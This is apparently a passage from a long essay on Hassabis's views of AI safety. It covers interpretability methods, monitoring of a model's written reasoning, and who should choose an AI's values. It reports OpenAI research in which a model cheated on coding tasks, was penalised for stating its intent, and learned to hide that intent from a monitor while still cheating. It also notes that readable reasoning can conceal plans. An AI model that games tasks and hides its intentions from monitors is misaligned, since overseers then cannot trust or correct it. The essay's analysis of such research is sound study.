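Here b is a constant, each d is a fixed pattern from a large learned dictionary, and each f is that pattern's strength. Training keeps nearly all the f values at zero, so only a few patterns account for any one state. Researchers hoped that each pattern would match an idea a person could recognise. If one pattern stood for deceiving the user, a monitor could track its strength.

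In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders On Downstream Tasks* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested the method on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' requests. They compared it with a linear probe, a simple detector that takes a weighted sum of the model's internal numbers and learns the weights from labelled examples. The probe worked almost perfectly, even on kinds of request that were not in its training examples. Detectors built from a handful of the autoencoder's patterns did clearly worse on those unfamiliar requests.

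As a result, the team gave sparse autoencoders lower priority, though it still thought them useful for exploring what a model has learned. In December 2025, Nanda and colleagues explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they had moved from trying to reverse-engineer models completely to working on problems where they could measure whether interpretability helped.

This was one method on one kind of task, and the probe's success is good news for anyone who wants a working guardrail. But a probe needs labelled examples of what it is meant to detect. Harmful requests are easy to collect, while examples of a model really trying to deceive its developers are rare, so researchers mostly have to stage them. A probe trained on staged lies might miss real ones. Sparse autoencoders had seemed to offer a way to find problems nobody had thought to look for, and Hassabis has worried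 about something close to such problems since 2015.

### Reading what a model writes

Developers can also read a model's written reasoning, which takes no special tools. Hassabis told Patel that he could not have found the chess moves that Garry Kasparov or Magnus Carlsen would play, but they could explain a move to him afterwards and he would understand it. An AI system might explain itself in the same way, if its developers were confident that the explanation matched its actual reasoning.

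That condition is hard to meet. A grandmaster could leave out the real reason for a move and still give an explanation that satisfied a weaker player. In chess, the weaker player can at least play on and see how the move turns out.

Training can even teach a model to leave things out of its written reasoning. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI studied a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. It often wrote in its reasoning that it meant to cheat, so a second model could catch it by reading that reasoning. The researchers then penalised the model during training for stating its intent. With enough of this training, it learned to hide its intentions and kept cheating.

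This probably happens because a model penalised in training for writing about a shortcut can avoid the penalty by taking the shortcut without writing about it. The researchers advised developers not to put strong pressure on the reasoning itself, even though doing so is an easy way to make the reasoning look better.

Leaving the reasoning alone does not guarantee that it is honest either. Baker and colleagues knew the cheating had continued because they could check the programs the model wrote. Developers might have no such check for subtler misbehaviour.

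This exposes a weakness in the July essay. A model could pass a test that requires human-readable tokens and still hide its plans, because reasoning in plain language can leave out what matters. A better test would be to compare what a model writes with what it does, and to ask developers whether they had trained on the reasoning.

If neither reading a model's reasoning nor examining its internals explains it completely, developers have to decide whether to wait for a complete explanation. The change of direction by Google DeepMind's interpretability team is weak evidence about what is possible in the long run. Full understanding may be out of reach for now, or there may be too little time to wait for it. The difference matters little to Hassabis's argument, because he expects AGI within a few years.

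Settling for partial understanding that works is probably the right choice, but it means safety depends mostly on the other guardrails, and Hassabis has said that the ones he knows of will not contain a system smarter than people. His answer at Davos, as in the July essay, was that the work needs time. He called technical safety "a very tractable problem if we have the time and space".

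## Whose values should be built in

Even if developers could give a system exactly the values they wanted and check that it had them, somebody would still have to decide what those values should be. Since 2024, Hassabis has said at least five times who this should be, sometimes in only a sentence or two, and he has not always named the same people.

### Hassabis's answers

When Patel asked in 2024 whether a private company would still control superhuman AI, Hassabis said the technology was "much bigger than any one company or even industry in general". He said governments, universities and civil society would have to work on it together, and the whole of society should help decide what to use the models for, ideally with a discussion at "sort of the UN level". On Google DeepMind's podcast later that year, he rejected a single system for everyone. Countries would cooperate to find safe designs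 for AGI, and different people and countries would then run their own systems built on those designs.

In February 2025 Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, wrote in a company post, *Responsible AI*, that "democracies should lead in AI development". The values they named were freedom, equality and respect for human rights. That spring he told Perrigo that the world needed international standards for how AI systems get built, "what designs and goals we give them", and how people use them. In the July 2026 essay, he wanted the United States to start by setting up its standards body. He hoped shared international standards would follow. He wrote that questions such as what values to live by "cannot and should not be left to technologists alone".

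The podcast answer separates the safety of a design from the values of the people who use it, so international standards could cover safety and leave those values alone. The word "goals" in the Perrigo interview is harder to reconcile with this, because the more goals an international standard fixes, the less each country can choose. Hassabis probably meant that a few goals should be off limits everywhere, but he has not said how many.

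His answers about who writes the shared part are harder to reconcile. A discussion at the UN would include many governments that are not democracies, while the 2025 post says democracies should lead, and the 2026 plan starts with the United States alone. Hassabis could fairly reply that these are steps towards the same end, and that the United States can act much faster than the UN. His proposed tests also mostly concern hacking, biological weapons and deception. American and Chinese officials presumably agree that a chatbot should not help someone make smallpox, even though they disagree about free speech. Starting with the United States is therefore much easier to defend for these tests than it would be for political or religious content.

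Hassabis is also less sure of democracy than the 2025 post suggests, which makes democratic values a less settled foundation. Perrigo suggested to him that citizens won democracy partly because they could withhold their labour, and that AGI might take this power away. Hassabis replied that democracy was "not a panacea", that there might be something better, and that the world would need a new political philosophy.

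### Why finding the right values would not be enough

Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, has written about the problem in much more detail than Hassabis. His paper *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) separates the technical task of getting values into a system from the normative question of which values to put there and who has the right to decide.

Gabriel doubts that engineers can finish the technical task first and load in whatever values people choose later, because the method may favour some values over others. Reinforcement learning maximises a total, which makes it resemble utilitarianism, the theory that the right act produces the most happiness overall. Rights work differently, since they rule out some acts however large the benefit. If a developer subtracts a penalty of 1,000 from the reward whenever the system violates a right, the system will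 still come out ahead by violating it if it gains 1,001 elsewhere. Any finite penalty can be outweighed in the same way. This worry has weakened because today's language models can follow written rules about rights far better than the systems Gabriel had in mind in 2020, but developers still train them partly by reinforcement learning.

If a system learns its values from people, somebody still has to decide whose behaviour it learns from, and whether to include people who are cruel or fanatical. A company that trains a model on human ratings makes this decision when it recruits the raters and writes their instructions. Gabriel adds that no amount of data about what people do or believe can establish what they ought to do, because everyone might be mistaken.

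Gabriel then argues that even discovering the true morality would not solve the problem. He draws on the political philosopher John Rawls, who held that people can reason carefully and in good faith and still reach different views about how to live, a position Gabrielِ calls value pluralism. Anyone who built the true morality into a powerful AI system would therefore be imposing it on people who could see no reason to accept it. He wants a fair way of choosing principles for AI that people with different moral views could endorse.

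He considers three ways to do this. People could look for principles that most moral traditions already support, each for its own reasons. They could ask what rules they would accept if they did not know what their position in society would be. Or they could combine everyone's views by some voting procedure.

Human rights are the obvious candidate for principles that already have wide support. Some people defend them because they think life is sacred, others because they think rights reduce suffering, and Gabriel cites justifications from African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought. But the most widely accepted rights, such as protection from violence, give an assistant little guidance in an ordinary conversation. Rights to goods such as healthcare would give it more guidance but have less support.

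People can also agree on general words while disagreeing about what they mean. Gabriel discusses a review of 84 sets of ethical principles for AI, which found convergence on transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy, but interpretations of these principles differed considerably between documents. Companies had written more of the documents than any other kind of organisation, and Africa, South and Central America and Central Asia were underrepresented.

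In a later paper, *A Matter of Principle*, Gabriel and Keeling criticise two common targets for alignment, human intentions and being "helpful, honest and harmless". They argue that both give too little guidance when a system deals with several parties, and that neither has the right kind of justification. For example, an assistant that screens tenants for a landlord could carry out the landlord's intentions perfectly and still deny applicants the fair treatment they are owed. Gabriel and Keeling want principles that come from a fair process and that developers can justify to everyone a system affects. Gabriel had earlier argued that some AI systems must meet a standard of public justification and that their designers should pay particular attention to the worst-off.

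This standard is more demanding than anything Hassabis has set out. He says more people should take part, but Gabriel asks what they could reasonably accept once they have, which is a harder question and probably the right one.

### One assistant in two countries

Imagine people in two countries use the same assistant. One country allows doctors to help terminally ill patients die under strict conditions, and the other forbids it. A dying woman asks the assistant whether she can get this help. Most people in the permissive country want it to explain the legal procedure, while most people in the other want it to tell her the practice is illegal and describe the palliative care she can have, and there are thoughtful people on both sides.

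Under the arrangement Hassabis described on the podcast, the two versions could share a core set of rules. These might require the assistant to be truthful about her illness and the law, never encourage her to die, tell her about pain relief, and keep the conversation private. Each country would then add its own instructions, so she would get different answers in the two countries, but both would follow the core rules. The company would not have to decide whether assisted dying is wrong, and neither country would have to accept the other's view. This would be an achievement, and the same arrangement could handle many other disagreements that are no harder than this one.

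Suppose she lives in the country that forbids it and asks whether she could travel to the other. The truthful answer may be yes, but her government regards that answer as helping to arrange a crime. Somebody has to decide whether honesty or local law comes first. If honesty comes first, the core overrules a democratic majority on a matter the arrangement was supposed to leave to that majority. If local law comes first, a worse government could use the same rule to make the assistant lie about an election.

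Each country also has a minority that disagrees with its law. Local variation protects these people from a foreign company's values but not from their neighbours'. Letting every user choose would protect them, but it would make the country's instructions pointless.

Human rights do not settle the debate over assisted dying, since one side can appeal to the right to life and the other to the right to a private life. The European Court of Human Rights has treated the choice of how and when to die as part of private life, but has declined to make states permit assisted dying. It allows them a "margin of appreciation", which is some room to apply a shared right in their own way. This is fairly close to what Hassabis seems to want for AI, and it works tolerably well because a court decides where the margin ends. He does not propose an equivalent of that court in any of his five answers.

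Gabriel expected problems like this. He thinks country-by-country alignment has limits, partly because some widely held local beliefs are oppressive, and whoever controls a territory should not automatically decide how AI treats the people in it. He also points out that decent societies with different moralities still come into conflict. His other reason is that advanced AI may be hard to divide by country. This looks weaker for chatbots, because a developer can easily give one model different instructions in different places, but it still applies to agents that act across borders. An agent negotiating between a family in one country and a hospital in another cannot follow both sets of local values when they conflict.

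### The Habermas Machine

Researchers at Google DeepMind built a system to mediate between people who disagree about politics and tested whether it could help them find common ground (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024, *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*). They called it the Habermas Machine after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that legitimate rules are ones people could agree on in a free and equal discussion.

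Participants in small groups wrote their opinions on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age. A language model then drafted several statements meant to express the group's shared view. A second model, trained on people's preferences, predicted how each member would rank the drafts, and the system used those predictions to simulate an election. If the model predicted that three of five members would prefer draft A to draft B, A beat B, and a draft that beat all the others won. Members then criticised the winning statement, and the system used their criticisms to revise it.

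The revision matters because an election like this could simply give the majority what it wants. The researchers analysed the wording and found that successful statements respected the majority's position while including dissenters' points.

The study's 5,734 participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points after the discussion, roughly equivalent to 100 evenly split people ending up 54 to 46. An online citizens' assembly of about 200 people, chosen to resemble the British population, produced similar results.

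These are decent results, though the comparison was fairly easy because the human mediators were participants with a financial incentive to write well, not professionals. Everyone lived in the United Kingdom, so they shared institutions and much of their political culture. The system also did not check facts, so a group could agree on something false. An eight-point shift among British people discussing the voting age is weak evidence that Iran and Sweden could agree on what an assistant should say about religion.

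The study's engineering is now mainly of historical interest, since it used Chinchilla, a language model from 2022. A current model could surely write better statements, but the quality of the writing was never the main obstacle. Tessler and colleagues did not use the agreed statements to set an AI system's values. OpenAI came closer in *Collective alignment* (2025), when it asked more than 1,000 people around the world how its models should behave and compared their views with its Model Spec. OpenAI itself decided which suggested changes to make to the Spec, adopting some and rejecting others.

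The philosophers Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov doubt that methods like these can make a model's answers legitimate. According to MINT, their research group, they examined crowdsourcing, training on human ratings, and training on a written list of principles, and concluded that all three fall short where people reasonably disagree about morality. Voters can remove a government at the next election, but people who took part in a company's survey have no such power over the company. The philosophers' standard may therefore be reasonable, even though elections also leave many people with results they reject.

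### A company decides in practice

The main objection to Hassabis's position is that he says society should choose an AI's values, but Google chooses Gemini's. Google also has a poor record of keeping its promises to share or limit that power.

In *DeepMind and Google*, Hodson asked who was in charge after Google bought DeepMind in 2014. Google promised at the time to set up an ethics board, and the founders reportedly signed an agreement that would put DeepMind's AGI technology under the board's control. Google never published the members' names, so outsiders could not judge whether the board was independent or did anything.

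The founders then spent years negotiating for more independence. According to Olson's Wall Street Journal report, *Google Unit DeepMind Tried—and Failed—to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021), they had considered a legal structure that non-profit groups use, because they thought a single company should not control such powerful technology. In spring 2021 Hassabis told staff that the talks were over and that a board of mostly senior Google executives would review the ethics of DeepMind's work. DeepMind's leaders had therefore accepted the objection and tried to act on it, but Google refused.

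The pledge against military use lasted longer. Hassabis had obtained it as a condition of the sale, and in 2018 Google adopted AI principles that ruled out weapons. Google dropped that commitment in February 2025, announcing its new principles in the same post in which Hassabis and Manyika said that democracies should lead. Perrigo reported that by then Google was selling AI services, including DeepMind's technology, to the armed forces of the United States and Israel.

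Perrigo asked Hassabis whether he had compromised to build AGI. "No, I don't think so," he replied. He said the world had become more dangerous and nobody could assume that democratic values would win. Open-source models had also made much of the technology available to anyone, so he wanted DeepMind's specialised work to go where it was the best in the world, such as cyber defence and biosecurity. He called this a moral duty. "Nothing's changed about our principles," he said, because the company still had to find that the benefits substantially outweighed the risk of harm, and to respect international law and human rights.

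This position has considerable merit. Democracies have armies, and a rule that stops a company from helping to defend a hospital against hackers because the request comes from a defence ministry is not obviously moral. But the change is important because outsiders could check a ban on weapons work fairly easily, whereas now the company itself weighs the benefits against the harms. Google and the employees who object to its military contracts can also both appeal to "human rights", which is the same weakness Gabriel found in the 84 codes.

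The history is also a reason not to rely on one person's good intentions. Hassabis seems to have wanted outside control of AGI and to have lost that argument inside Google. He stopped running Google DeepMind day to day in August 2026, so even if his views are sound, users now depend more on other managers holding the same views.

His most recent attempt to widen the discussion is the DeepMind Institute. *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI* (Curi, 2026) describes it as a forum for researchers inside and outside the company. Hassabis wrote its opening essay with Manyika and Shane Legg, another DeepMind founder. The institute publishes essays on subjects such as economic policy and what a good society with AGI would look like, with a disclaimer that readers should not take them as Google's official view. The disclaimer gives the writers some freedom, but it also means that Google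 has not committed to following their recommendations.

H. Mustafa Akyol has a related worry about the philosophers AI companies hire. In an essay presented by The Philosopher (2026), in *Your Sunday Read*, he argues that institutions can lead thinkers to apply an existing framework and stop asking whether it is legitimate. Gabriel is a partial counterexample, since his published work gives critics of his employer some of their best arguments. But publishing a standard for fair decisions doesn't give him the power to make Google meet it.

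Hassabis's standards body would take some power away from the companies, but its tests are about danger. A company whose model passed could still decide how the model talks to a dying woman about the law or to a teenager about God.
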